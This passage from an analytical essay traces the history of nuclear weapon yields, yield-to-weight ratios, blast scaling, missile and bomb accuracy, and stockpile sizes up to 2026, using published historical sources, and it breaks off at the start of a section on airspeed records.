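This alone doesn't explain why the first atomic bombs were so strong, since early versions of a new technology often use it badly. Grace gives the example of jet-powered cars, which could in principle go much faster than piston-engined ones, but the first to break the speed record did so only narrowly. She attributes the difference to critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Below that amount there is no nuclear explosion, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it.

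Even the weakest pure fission warheads in the range given by the weapon designer Theodore Taylor released 500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Taylor's range as 0.0005 to 0.1 kilotons per kilogram, while TNT, by definition, yields 0.000001. A reader objected that feeble nuclear bombs do exist. A badly made one can go off too early and "fizzle", and the American Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. The objection is fair for total yield but doesn't apply to energy per kilogram.

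Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram underwent fission. Although about 98% of the uranium was wasted, the whole bomb, including its casing, was still about 3,400 times as strong as the same weight of TNT.

### From Nagasaki to the Tsar Bomba

Yields kept growing for 16 years after the war. The main records, from Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, are these:

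| Date | Explosion | Yield | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Nagasaki | 20 kt | |
| November 1952 | First test of a multi-megaton hydrogen bomb design | 10 Mt | 10 months |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo (US) | 15 Mt | 2.3 years |
| October 1961 | Tsar Bomba (USSR) | 50 Mt | 4.4 years |

Hydrogen bombs made most of this growth possible. In the design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, radiation from a fission bomb (the "primary") compresses a separate capsule of fuel (the "secondary"), in which light nuclei fuse. Designers can raise the yield by enlarging the secondary or adding a third stage. A pure fission bomb is much harder to enlarge because all the pieces have to stay below critical mass until firing.

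The Soviet Union dropped the Tsar Bomba over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961. The bomb was 8 metres long and weighed about 27 tonnes. Its fireball was nearly 10 kilometres across, and the cloud rose to about 67 kilometres.

Between Nagasaki and the Tsar Bomba, the largest yield grew 2,500-fold in 16.2 years. These two data points give a doubling time of 16.2 × 0.693 / ln(2,500), or about 1.4 years. Platt's faster figure, a doubling every six months, fits a series that starts with conventional bombs and so includes the jump to atomic bombs in 1945.

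If yields had kept doubling about every 1.4 years, they would have doubled about 45 more times between October 1961 and October 2026, increasing by a factor of 35 trillion. The largest bomb would now yield nearly 2,000 trillion megatons. Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* puts one megaton at 4.18 × 10¹⁵ joules, so this bomb would release about 7 × 10³⁰ joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in five hours. If the trend then continued until about 2034, the largest bomb would release enough energy to blow the Earth apart against its own gravity.

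Nobody has tested anything larger since. The Soviet Union came closest in 1962, the last year of atmospheric tests by both superpowers, with explosions of about 19, 21 and 24.2 megatons. The National Interest's *How the Cold War Arms Race Meant Bigger and Bigger Bombs* links these tests to warheads for long-range missiles. The largest weapon the United States ever fielded was the Mark 41, a bomb of about 25 megatons from around 1960. By 2021 its largest was the B83, at 1.2 megatons, about a twentieth of the Mark 41's yield.

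The growth slowed before it stopped. The right-hand column of the table is based on only four points and leaves out some smaller records before 1952, but the pattern is clear enough. Most of the 2,500-fold increase came with the hydrogen bomb, which had raised yields 500-fold by November 1952. The next nine years added only a factor of five. Soviet yields grew faster, from 1.6 megatons in the country's first true hydrogen bomb test in 1955 to 50 megatons six years later, doubling every 1.2 years. But the Soviet Union was catching up with a design that both sides already had, and the world record grew much more slowly over the same period.

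The years from 1945 to 1961 contain two discontinuities in explosive yield, fission and then fusion, followed by a few years of making fusion bombs bigger. The period is therefore a poor example of exponential growth, even though a single average doubling time makes it look like one.

#### The comparison with Moore's law

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, made the best-known recent case that bombs have improved faster than any other technology, even microchips, in *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2022). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Smil notes in the opening passage, reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Vaclav Smil* (2023), that the count rose from 2,300 in 1971 to more than 50 billion half a century later. By contrast, top travel speeds rose less than tenfold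 in the twentieth century, and the tallest skyscrapers grew 2.4-fold. In an earlier IEEE Spectrum article, Smil put typical gains outside microchips at 1.5 to 3% a year.

He started with the German V-2 missile, which he called the most powerful explosive weapon at the end of the war. It carried 910 kilograms of explosive, with an energy of 3.5 gigajoules. The Tsar Bomba released 60 million times as much energy, compared with a factor of about 22 million for chips.

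However, the V-2 is the wrong starting point because the Allies had a ten-ton bomb. Brodie and colleagues estimated that it held about six tons of explosive. From that baseline, explosive power grew about 8-million-fold, which is less than the improvement in chips.

The choice of end date matters even more. Smil measures the growth of bombs only to their peak in 1961, but that of chips almost to the present. If both periods run to about the present, explosive power doubled about every three years on average from the V-2 onwards, compared with about every two years for chips. Even that average overstates recent growth, because all the growth came in the first 17 of those 78 years and there has been none in the past six decades.

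### Energy per kilogram

A government can get a bigger explosion by building a bigger bomb, so the yield-to-weight ratio, the yield divided by the mass of the whole weapon, is a better measure than yield alone of how well designers use that mass. Wellerstein calculated it for American nuclear weapons from published weights and yields, using the lowest listed weight and highest listed yield for each weapon.

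| Weapon | Yield | Weight | Kilotons per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy, 1945 | 15 kt | 4,400 kg | 0.003 |
| Fat Man, 1945 | 20 kt | 4,700 kg | 0.004 |
| Mark 41, about 1960 | 25 Mt | 4,800 kg | 5.2 |
| Tsar Bomba, 1961, full design | 100 Mt | 27,000 kg | 3.7 |
| W-76 submarine warhead, 1978 | 100 kt | 164 kg | 0.6 |

Fat Man used its nuclear material far more efficiently than Little Boy, with about 15% of its plutonium undergoing fission. But its ratio of yield to weight was barely better, because this efficiency required heavy equipment. The explosive lenses weighed about 2,400 kilograms, the outer case 1,400 and an aluminium sphere around the assembly 520.

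From Little Boy to the Mark 41, the ratio of yield to weight grew about 1,500-fold in 15 years, doubling every 1.4 years, almost exactly as fast as the largest yield. This growth could not have lasted, because a kilogram of fuel can release only so much energy. A kilogram of uranium-235 releases 17 kilotons if it fissions completely, and a kilogram of lithium deuteride, the usual fusion fuel, releases 50 kilotons if all of it fuses. Little Boy's ratio could double fewer than 14 times before reaching 50 kilotons per kilogram, so at the pace of the 1950s it would have reached that limit by about 1965.

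In practice, warheads stopped well below the theoretical limit on yield per kilogram. Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best strategic warheads had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram, and that this was probably near the practical limit. A bomb starts to fly apart as soon as it explodes, before all its fuel has reacted, and the primary and casing add weight without adding much energy.

That practical limit is less certain than the theoretical one. In 1961 American officials believed that the weapons laboratories could build a 100-megaton bomb weighing 13,600 kilograms, or 7.4 kilotons per kilogram. After the tests of 1962 they thought a 50-megaton bomb might be possible at 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram. Nobody built either bomb, so it is hard to know how optimistic these estimates were. Even if they were right, Taylor's figure is only about three doublings below the theoretical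 maximum.

Brodie and colleagues broadly anticipated this in February 1946. Bernard Brodie, the strategist who wrote their chapters on the weapon itself, expected designers to use fissionable material more efficiently but thought progress was "bound to flatten out" far short of 100% efficiency. He also warned against comparing the atomic bomb with the early steam engine, which engineers improved for a century. He thought the bomb had less room for improvement because its designers could draw on highly developed technology from the start.

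All American warheads in service when Wellerstein drew up his figures had yield-to-weight ratios between about 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, below the Mark 41's. High ratios are easiest to reach in very large bombs, and from the 1960s the armed forces wanted warheads small enough to put several on one missile. Miniaturization, which the record ratio doesn't measure, kept improving for some time after that record stopped rising. The W-76 has five times the yield of Fat Man at about a thirtieth of the weight, and all the American weapons that pack between 100 kilotons and a megaton into less than 1,000 kilograms date from after 1962.

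### Twice the yield, less than twice the damage

Blast spreads outward and fills a growing volume of air. To knock down buildings at a given distance, it needs roughly a certain amount of energy for each cubic metre it has filled. Twice the energy can therefore fill twice the volume to the same strength. But the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield:

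radius ∝ yield^(1/3)

area ∝ yield^(2/3)

| Increase in yield | Increase in radius | Increase in area | Area per ton of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 46% |
| 100-fold | 4.6-fold | 22-fold | 22% |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10% |
| 2,500-fold (Nagasaki to Tsar Bomba) | 13.6-fold | 184-fold | 7% |

The area a bomb could destroy therefore grew 184-fold from Nagasaki to the Tsar Bomba, doubling about every 2.2 years, compared with 1.4 years for energy. The rule also explains why Dupuy's figures rose much less in 1945 than the energies did. A bomb with twenty thousand times the energy of a one-ton warhead should destroy about 740 times the area, and Dupuy's figures rose by a factor of 689.

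In 1946, Brodie wrote that increasing a bomb's radius of destruction from one mile to ten would take a thousand times the power but destroy only a hundred times the area. The military gain would be smaller still, because a circle ten miles in radius would include a lot of land that an attacker had no reason to destroy. He concluded that scarce uranium or plutonium would be much better used to make extra bombs than a more powerful one. There was even less reason to use a larger bomb on small and medium-sized cities, since one of the Nagasaki type would destroy them anyway.

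He illustrated the point with TNT. Nothing had ever prevented an air force from putting 20,000 tons of it in one bomb, but in forty years nobody had put in more than six tons.

Brodie thought the best size for a fission bomb might be considerably larger than the Nagasaki bomb, because the share of the material that reacts rises with the bomb's size. But he argued that an enormous increase in power was unlikely "either soon or later". Within seven years, the United States had achieved a 500-fold increase. His argument about economy assumed that extra power would require proportionally more fissionable material, an assumption that fusion fuel undermined. The geometric argument against larger bombs still applied to hydrogen bombs, and it eventually prevailed.

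By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to about 15 kilometres, and a 100-megaton bomb out to about 33. Ten 10-megaton bombs would weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb but damage more than twice the area. American newspapers carried much the same argument against the Soviet bomb in 1961.

Damage grows more slowly than yield, but how much more slowly depends on whether it is measured by radius or area. Wellerstein describes the 100-megaton bomb as only a little more than twice as damaging as the 10-megaton one, which is true of the radius. A reader of his companion article objected that the area is nearly five times as large. Wellerstein defended the use of radius in his reply in *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), because it shows how far from its target a bomb can fall and still destroy it. By that reasoning, more accurate missiles removed much of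 the need for large yields.

At still higher yields the cube-root rule breaks down, because most of the air lies within about 15 kilometres of the ground. A fireball wider than that pushes through the top of this dense layer, and much of the extra energy goes up into space instead of along the ground. The range of heat damage grows considerably faster with yield than the range of blast damage. A 1963 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton bomb exploding 45 kilometres up could start fires across a circle 800 kilometres wide, about the size of France.

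### The bombs that nobody fielded

Physics therefore makes very large bombs wasteful, but it limits only their yield per kilogram, not their total yield. Weapon designers planned much larger bombs than the Tsar Bomba, and Wellerstein has reconstructed many of these plans from declassified files and Russian memoirs.

| Years | Design or proposal | Yield | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–56 | Gnomon (US) | 1,000 Mt | Livermore laboratory planned a prototype test, which never took place |
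| 1954 | Sundial (US) | 10,000 Mt | Never got beyond design work |
| 1956–58 | RDS-202 (USSR) | 20–30 Mt | Soviet engineers built it, then took it apart |
| 1957–58 | Strategic Air Command's bomb (US) | 60 Mt | Fell foul of a presidential cap on test yields |
| 1958–59 | Air Force study (US) | 100–1,000 Mt | Air Force postponed a decision |
| 1961 | Tsar Bomba (USSR) | 100 Mt | Soviet Union tested it at half strength |
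| 1963 | Bomb for the B-52 (US) | 50–65 Mt | The United States kept test casings ready but built no bomb |

Teller presented Gnomon and Sundial at a secret meeting in July 1954, four months after Castle Bravo. Gnomon was to serve as the trigger for Sundial. Other scientists at the meeting were shocked, and one thought such a bomb would contaminate the Earth. The physicist I. I. Rabi suspected the proposal was an "advertising stunt", but Livermore worked on Gnomon for several more years. It is unclear whether either would have worked. But if the United States had built Sundial by 1961, the peak of the curve would have been 200 times higher, and the same calculation would have given a doubling time of about ten months.

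The reasons for stopping differed from case to case. The Soviet Union had RDS-202 ready for testing in autumn 1956, but its scientists couldn't reliably predict the weather, which would affect both the fallout and the reach of the blast. Officials postponed the test and had the bomb dismantled two years later. In the United States, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of building the bombs, asked President Eisenhower whether a 60-megaton weapon was consistent with moral law. The study that followed advised against developing it, mainly because of the bad publicity it would bring at home and abroad. The study did not treat a large bomb as morally different from any other weapon of mass destruction.

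Concern about fallout also limited the yield of the Tsar Bomba. Andrei Sakharov, who led the project, calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years through radioactive carbon alone. Worried about these consequences, he had the uranium-238 in the bomb's last stage replaced with lead, which halved the yield to 50 megatons and cut the fission products to a small fraction. The highest point on the yield curve is therefore half of what the design allowed.

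Aircraft also limited yield. The Tsar Bomba was too big for the bomb bay of its specially adapted plane and had to hang partly outside. In 1963, American planners asked how large a yield would fit in a B-52, and the answer was 50 megatons, or perhaps 65. The first such bomb could not have been ready before 1966. By then, a record yield that doubled every 1.4 years would have reached about 400 megatons. Even if the United States had built the bomb, the record would have risen only slightly, if at all.

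How far the treaties were responsible is debatable. The two superpowers had voluntarily stopped testing from the end of 1958 until 1961. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere but left underground tests legal. A 50-megaton fireball has a radius of about 5 kilometres, and the deepest mine is about 4 kilometres deep, so underground testing at that yield was not feasible. The Atomic Energy Commission told the White House and Congress that very high yields were the one area in which it could learn little after a ban, so the United States had to choose between the treaty and developing such weapons.

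The choice was easier because the military case for very high-yield bombs was weak, though not as weak as officials claimed in public. After the Soviet test, the White House said it had considered such weapons years earlier and found no essential military use for them. Yet in March 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, formally requested one, with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A few months later, while defending the treaty before Congress, he said the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons. Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told President Kennedy that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb but would accept assurances that the laboratories could develop a 50-megaton one without a test. The Defense Department privately considered bombs of this size much better than smaller ones against deeply buried bunkers.

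In 1962 a scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, reported that the military would feel good with a few very high-yield bombs in the stockpile, even though no known target justified them. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States kept preparing for a Soviet breach. Sandia built two casings so that the country could test a 50- to 100-megaton bomb within 90 days. One was the largest that a B-52 could hold, and the other was so big that crews had to remove the bomb-bay doors. The Soviet Union never broke the treaty, and in 1976 Sandia gave the smaller casing's transporter to NASA, which used it to load test vehicles for the Space Shuttle's parachutes.

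## Missile and bomb accuracy, and the fall in total megatonnage

Missiles kept getting more accurate for about thirty years after the largest bombs stopped growing. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half of the shots land.

### What a smaller miss is worth

When the US Senate held hearings on the SALT II arms treaty in 1979, witnesses compared American and Soviet missiles by a lethality parameter, K:

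K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the yield in megatons, and CEP is in nautical miles (1,852 metres each). K measures a warhead's effectiveness against "hard" targets, mainly missile silos, which are underground shafts of reinforced concrete.

Hafemeister derives the formula in *Science and society test VIII*, a set of worked physics problems from the early 1980s. The radius of destruction again grows with the cube root of the yield Y, so an explosion destroys a silo that can withstand a pressure H out to a distance proportional to (Y/H)^(1/3). A warhead therefore succeeds if it lands within an area proportional to (Y/H)^(2/3). Half of the warheads land within an area proportional to CEP². Dividing the first area by the second, and leaving out H because it is a property of the target, gives K.

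Halving the CEP quadruples K. Quadrupling K with a bigger bomb instead would require eight times the yield, because 8^(2/3) = 4. By the same rule, a tenfold gain in accuracy raises K as much as a thousandfold increase in yield.

K also gives the chance that one warhead destroys one silo, using a constant that the physicist Kosta Tsipis worked out:

P = 1 − e^(−K / (0.22 × H^(2/3)))

H is measured in pounds per square inch (psi). An ordinary brick house collapses at about 5 psi, and Hafemeister assumed 2,000 psi for an American silo. He assumed that the attacking warhead, from the Soviet SS-18 missile, had a yield of 0.75 megatons and a CEP of 0.15 nautical miles, or about 280 metres. These values give a K of 36.7 and a 65% chance of destroying the silo. From there, a 10% smaller CEP improves the chance by about 11%, while a 10% larger yield improves it by only about 4%.

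Long-range missiles are hard to make accurate because their engines burn for only the first few minutes. The warhead then coasts, and a tiny error in its initial speed or direction becomes a large one at the target. The missile relies on inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track its motion without any outside signal. Hafemeister calculates the effect of errors on a simplified missile that leaves at 10 kilometres per second and lands 8,800 kilometres away. An error of one part in 100,000 in the speed moves the impact point by 176 metres. An error of about a thousandth of a degree in the vertical angle moves it by 203 metres, and an error half that size in the compass direction moves it by 100 metres. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(176² + 203² + 100²), or 287 metres. Engineers have to improve all the instruments together, because reducing the speed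 and vertical errors to a third while leaving the compass error unchanged would still give a total of 134 metres.

The error of American missiles fell from 5 miles in 1954 to a quarter of a mile in 1970, according to Hafemeister's figures, halving every 3.7 years on average. The 1954 figure is doubtful because the United States had no intercontinental missile in service until 1959. The 5 miles must have been a design goal.

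### From Polaris to Trident II

American submarine missiles provide a longer series. Their true CEPs are secret, so the table uses commonly published estimates. The last column shows the formula's result for a silo built to withstand 3,000 psi, assuming the missile works.

| Missile | In service | Yield per warhead | CEP | K | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris A-1 | 1960 | 600 kt | 1,800 m | 0.75 | 2% |
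| Polaris A-3 | 1964 | 200 kt | 900 m | 1.4 | 3% |
| Trident I | 1979 | 100 kt | 380 m | 5.1 | 11% |
| Trident II | 1990 | 475 kt | 90 m | 258 | 99.6% |

Over thirty years, the CEP shrank 20-fold, halving about every seven years. K rose about 340-fold, doubling every 3.6 years. The increase came entirely from accuracy, since Trident II's warhead has a lower yield than the first Polaris's. To get the same K at the first Polaris's accuracy, the Navy would have needed a warhead of about 3,800 megatons, 76 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba.

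Trident II can also carry the W-76, the 100-kiloton warhead that Trident I carried. The W-76 had an 11% chance of destroying this silo when launched on Trident I and has about an 86% chance on Trident II, because it lands four times closer to the target.

The CEP of submarine-launched missiles halved in the four years between the first Polaris and the third. It then halved about every twelve years until Trident I, and about every five years from Trident I to Trident II. Unlike a silo, a submarine moves, so the missile's starting position has to be estimated at launch. Both Tridents sight on a star during flight to correct for errors in that estimate.

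The early figures are the least certain. If the first Polaris missed by twice as much, the rise in K would be four times as large and the CEP would have halved every 5.6 years. How well any of these missiles would perform in a war is also somewhat uncertain. Hafemeister points out that neither superpower had fired missiles over the North Pole, their wartime route, and that small errors in the map of the Earth's gravity could shift a whole group of shots to one side. A CEP measured from the centre of the group would not include this shift.

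The published accuracy of American submarine missiles has hardly changed since 1990, and Trident II is still in service. The Navy has instead improved the W-76 warhead with a fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion. If the warhead is about to overshoot a silo, the fuze can detonate it above the silo, before it lands too far beyond. This raises the chance of destroying the silo without reducing the CEP, so K does not reflect the improvement.

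### Nine thousand bombs, then four

The accuracy of conventional bombs improved by about as much. Richard Hallion, an Air Force historian, published the best-known comparison in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* (1995). It gives the number of unguided bombs needed for a 90% chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet, the size of a large building. The last row shows what the Air Force and the manufacturers claimed for laser-guided bombs after the Gulf War.

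| War | CEP | Bombs per target |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet (1,000 m) | 9,070 |
| Vietnam, unguided | 400 feet (120 m) | 176 |
| Gulf War (1991), laser-guided | about 10 feet (3 m) | 1 |

The first row is roughly right at best, because the evidence supports hardly anything more precise than "several thousand" bombs. If bombs scatter randomly around the aim point with a CEP of 3,300 feet, each has about one chance in 8,000 of hitting the building, and a 90% chance of a hit takes about 19,000 bombs, twice the published number. But the US Strategic Bombing Survey of 1945 found that about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet. With the same kind of scatter, that implies a CEP of about 1,760 feet, and 5,400 bombs would be enough.

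The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the 1991 air campaign in a 1997 report. In the cases it checked, pilots had dropped at least two laser-guided bombs on every target, and four on average, so the claim of "one target, one bomb" was too generous. More than nine in ten of the bombs dropped in that war were unguided. Even at four guided bombs per target, the gain since 1944 is about 2,300-fold, a doubling every 4.2 years.

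That average includes a sudden jump. American pilots were using laser-guided bombs in Vietnam from 1968, alongside the unguided ones in the table. They had flown hundreds of missions against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down, and laser-guided bombs did so in May 1972. An aircrew or a soldier on the ground marks the target with a laser beam, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. Accuracy no longer depends on predicting the wind and the bomb's fall from several kilometres up, so this one invention improved it far more than decades of better bombsights had.

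Satellite navigation similarly improved the accuracy of weapons that cannot detect their target. Hafemeister described the American system, now known as GPS, while it was still under development. A receiver finds its position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. In his example, moving the receiver by one metre changes the difference between two arrival times by 2.4 billionths of a second, and he expected a cruise missile to find its position to within about 10 metres. Unlike inertial navigation, satellite navigation does not lose accuracy as the weapon flies farther. Small drones have since made comparable precision much cheaper.

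### Did accuracy have to improve?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance that draws on many interviews with the engineers, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that accuracy improved because particular laboratories, military services and officials wanted it to, found the money and persuaded others that it was possible. He saw no natural trajectory towards smaller errors, though a steady line on a chart can suggest one. Once everyone expected the next missile to be more accurate, each side planned for it, and that planning helped make it happen.

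MacKenzie's history of the submarine missiles supports him. The Navy built Polaris to threaten cities, and an error of about a mile was small enough for that. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so it pushed for accuracy much earlier. The Navy got a missile able to destroy silos only after US policy had shifted toward hitting such targets from submarines as well. The irregular halving times in the table look more like the result of such decisions than of a law of progress.

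His best evidence comes from airliners, which also used inertial navigation. Airlines were satisfied with an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight, and from around 1970 they asked for cheaper and more reliable equipment instead of more accurate equipment. Airliner systems became cheaper and more reliable, but their accuracy stayed about the same, while missiles using closely related instruments became far more accurate. If accuracy improved regardless of demand, it should have improved in airliners too.

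In Stierwalt's interview *The Power of Nuclear Weapons with Dr. Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein gives an example of scientists creating demand for a weapon. They proposed putting a warhead on a submarine missile and promised they could do it, without yet knowing whether they could. In some other cases, he says, the armed forces admitted they had no need for a weapon but thought they should try it and see whether a need appeared.

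MacKenzie's account fits the Soviet Union less well. Soviet institutions were very different, yet Soviet missiles also became much more accurate, though later. One example is the SS-18, for which Hafemeister gives an expected CEP of 280 metres. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to be able to destroy the other's silos, so both had the same reason to improve accuracy, whichever laboratory argued for it. That is still a military demand and not a natural trajectory, but it is a more general cause than the ambitions of a few engineers, and it would probably have led to better accuracy eventually even if some of them had failed.

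### Where the gain runs out

Greater accuracy adds little once the error is much smaller than the radius of destruction. A 475-kiloton warhead destroys a 3,000-psi silo out to about 250 metres, according to Hafemeister's formula for blast pressure. With a CEP of 90 metres, nearly every Trident II warhead that works lands closer than that. Halving the CEP again would raise K from 258 to more than 1,000, but the chance of destroying the silo would rise only from 99.6% to almost 100%. Hafemeister warned that K can be misleading because a warhead with an enormous K can still destroy at most one silo. So across the same series of missiles, K grows exponentially while the number of silos destroyed per warhead follows an S-curve.

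The main limit is then the missile's reliability. If one in five missiles fails, a single missile can't have more than an 80% chance of destroying its target, however accurate it is.

Conventional bombs reach this limit when the error is smaller than the target. A bomb with a CEP of 10 feet, aimed at the middle of a building 60 feet wide, hits it almost every time if nothing goes wrong. Reducing the CEP to one foot would help only if the pilot wanted to hit a particular part of the building, such as a window.

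An attacker can still use extra accuracy to make the explosion smaller. With a CEP of 45 metres, a warhead of about 60 kilotons would have the same K as Trident II's 475-kiloton warhead. According to Hafemeister, US missiles had become 20 times more accurate by 1970, so by the cube rule their yields could have fallen 8,000-fold with no loss of effectiveness against the same target. Yields fell about 100-fold, from 9 megatons on the Titan missile to between 50 and 335 kilotons on later ones. He reasoned that the rest of the improvement in accuracy was used to destroy harder silos and make success more likely.

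### Can a nuclear arsenal still survive an attack?

Silos were meant to ensure that a country could strike back after a surprise attack, but reinforcing them with more concrete gives little protection against accurate missiles. In Hafemeister's example, a 0.75-megaton warhead has to land within 335 metres of a silo built to withstand 2,000 psi of blast pressure to destroy it. If the defender rebuilds the silo to withstand 5,000 psi, the warhead has to land within 245 metres, which a modest improvement in guidance would achieve.

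The political scientists Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is undermining both ways states have protected their nuclear weapons, hardening them and hiding them. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities. They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a 3,000-psi silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. They conclude that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should strengthen its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

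If one missile in five fails, the formula for K gives nearly the same two figures for Trident I (0.8 × 11%, or about 9%) and Trident II (0.8 × 99.6%, or 80%), which makes the estimate credible. Most of the improvement came with Trident II in 1990, more than a quarter of a century before the article, and the remaining 20% depends on reliability. Better accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the main reason silos have become more vulnerable since then.

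K applies only when the attacker knows where the target is. A missile that can hit within 90 metres of any point on the map is no use against a submarine whose position is unknown. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) raised this objection in *New Era or New Error?*, writing that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that the American submarine force was in growing danger. In their view, this cast doubt on a new era of counterforce against the United States. For submarines, the argument therefore depends on sensors, and evidence about warheads cannot settle it. The argument is stronger when the target country keeps most of its weapons in silos or at a few known bases.

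Some strategists think that even a vulnerable arsenal is enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes this optimistic position, which holds that a government will hesitate to attack if there is even a small chance of nuclear retaliation. A single surviving warhead could destroy a city, so an attacker that expects to eliminate 95% of an enemy's weapons may still find the risk unacceptable. Better data on CEPs would not settle whether leaders would reason this way in a crisis.

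### Fewer megatons, then fewer warheads

The US government has declassified the size and total yield of its nuclear stockpile for much of the Cold War. The total yield peaked in 1960, the year the first Polaris submarine went on patrol.

| Year | US warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,600 | 20,500 | 1.10 |
| 1961 | 22,200 | 10,900 | 0.49 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 12,800 | 0.41 |
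| 1994 | 11,000 | 2,400 | 0.22 |

Total megatonnage fell by nearly 90% in 34 years, halving about every 11 years. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads at the start of 2026. If the average yield is still what it was in 1994, those warheads add up to about 800 megatons, or 4% of the peak.

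Accuracy explains only part of the fall in total megatonnage. Almost half of the total disappeared between 1960 and 1961, when the United States had very few long-range missiles of any accuracy. That drop probably happened because the country retired an older generation of very large bombs. Later, the wish to fit several warheads on one missile mattered as much as accuracy. Wellerstein told Stierwalt that designers settled on a warhead about as big as a trash can, with perhaps 10 to 20 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

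Smaller warheads also waste less of their energy, because the area a warhead can destroy grows only with the two-thirds power of its yield. From 1960 to 1967, the total yield of the American stockpile fell by 38% while the number of warheads rose by 68%. The area the stockpile could destroy, estimated from average yields, fell by only about 13%. Neither total yield nor warhead count alone shows how much its destructive capacity changed in those years.

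The number of warheads in the world peaked much later, at about 70,300 in 1986 by Kristensen and colleagues' count. By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83%, to 12,187. The Federation's analysts point out that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements. The analysts also caution against comparing today's total with similar totals in the 1950s, because modern forces are far more capable.

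The decline in the total now comes entirely from taking apart old warheads that the armed forces had already retired. Estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in its table *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), show what lies behind it:

| Warheads worldwide | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| All in military stockpiles, including deployed | 9,614 | 9,745 |
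| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

Usable warheads are increasing again, by 131 in the year, or 1.4%. The real increase may be smaller, because Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes the Russian increase partly to new information about weapons that may have existed already. China added about 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each. North Korea has said that it wants to expand its arsenal "exponentially". Its estimated arsenal grew from 50 warheads to 60 in a year, or 20%. At that rate it would double in under four years, but two rough estimates aren't enough to show that the pace will last.

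The January 2026 figures cannot show any effect of the end of New START, because the treaty expired in February. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia also offered to keep to the limits for a year if the United States did the same, but in October Moscow said it had received no answer, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). In November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date and announced no talks on reducing weapons.

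SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that both Russia and the United States will deploy more warheads in the coming years, and that the world total will soon start to rise as dismantlement slows. Setting aside Russia, whose figure was revised, China is adding the most warheads, and it might pass 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 from 620 at the start of 2026 would take growth of almost 13% a year, compared with about 3% in 2025, and would still leave China with about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. At the latest rate of 131 additional warheads a year, the world total would take more than four centuries to return to its 1986 level. Any faster build-up will be harder to measure than the last one, because Kristensen and Korda now have to estimate American and Russian deployments without the treaty's declarations, which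 were the main official source.

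## The speed and cost of aircraft, missiles and ships

Nuclear warheads shrank as missiles became more accurate. The aircraft, missiles and ships that carry these warheads stopped getting faster decades ago, while their prices kept rising.

### Airspeed records

Official rules for airspeed records make them unusually easy to compare. These are some of the main steps:

| Date | Aircraft | Speed (km/h) | Growth per year since the row above |
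|---|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | Deperdussin racer (France) | 204 | |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 (Germany) | 755 | 5% |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor (UK) | 976 | 4% |
| October 1953 | F-100 prototype (US) | 1,215 | 3% |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 (UK) | 1,822 | 19% |
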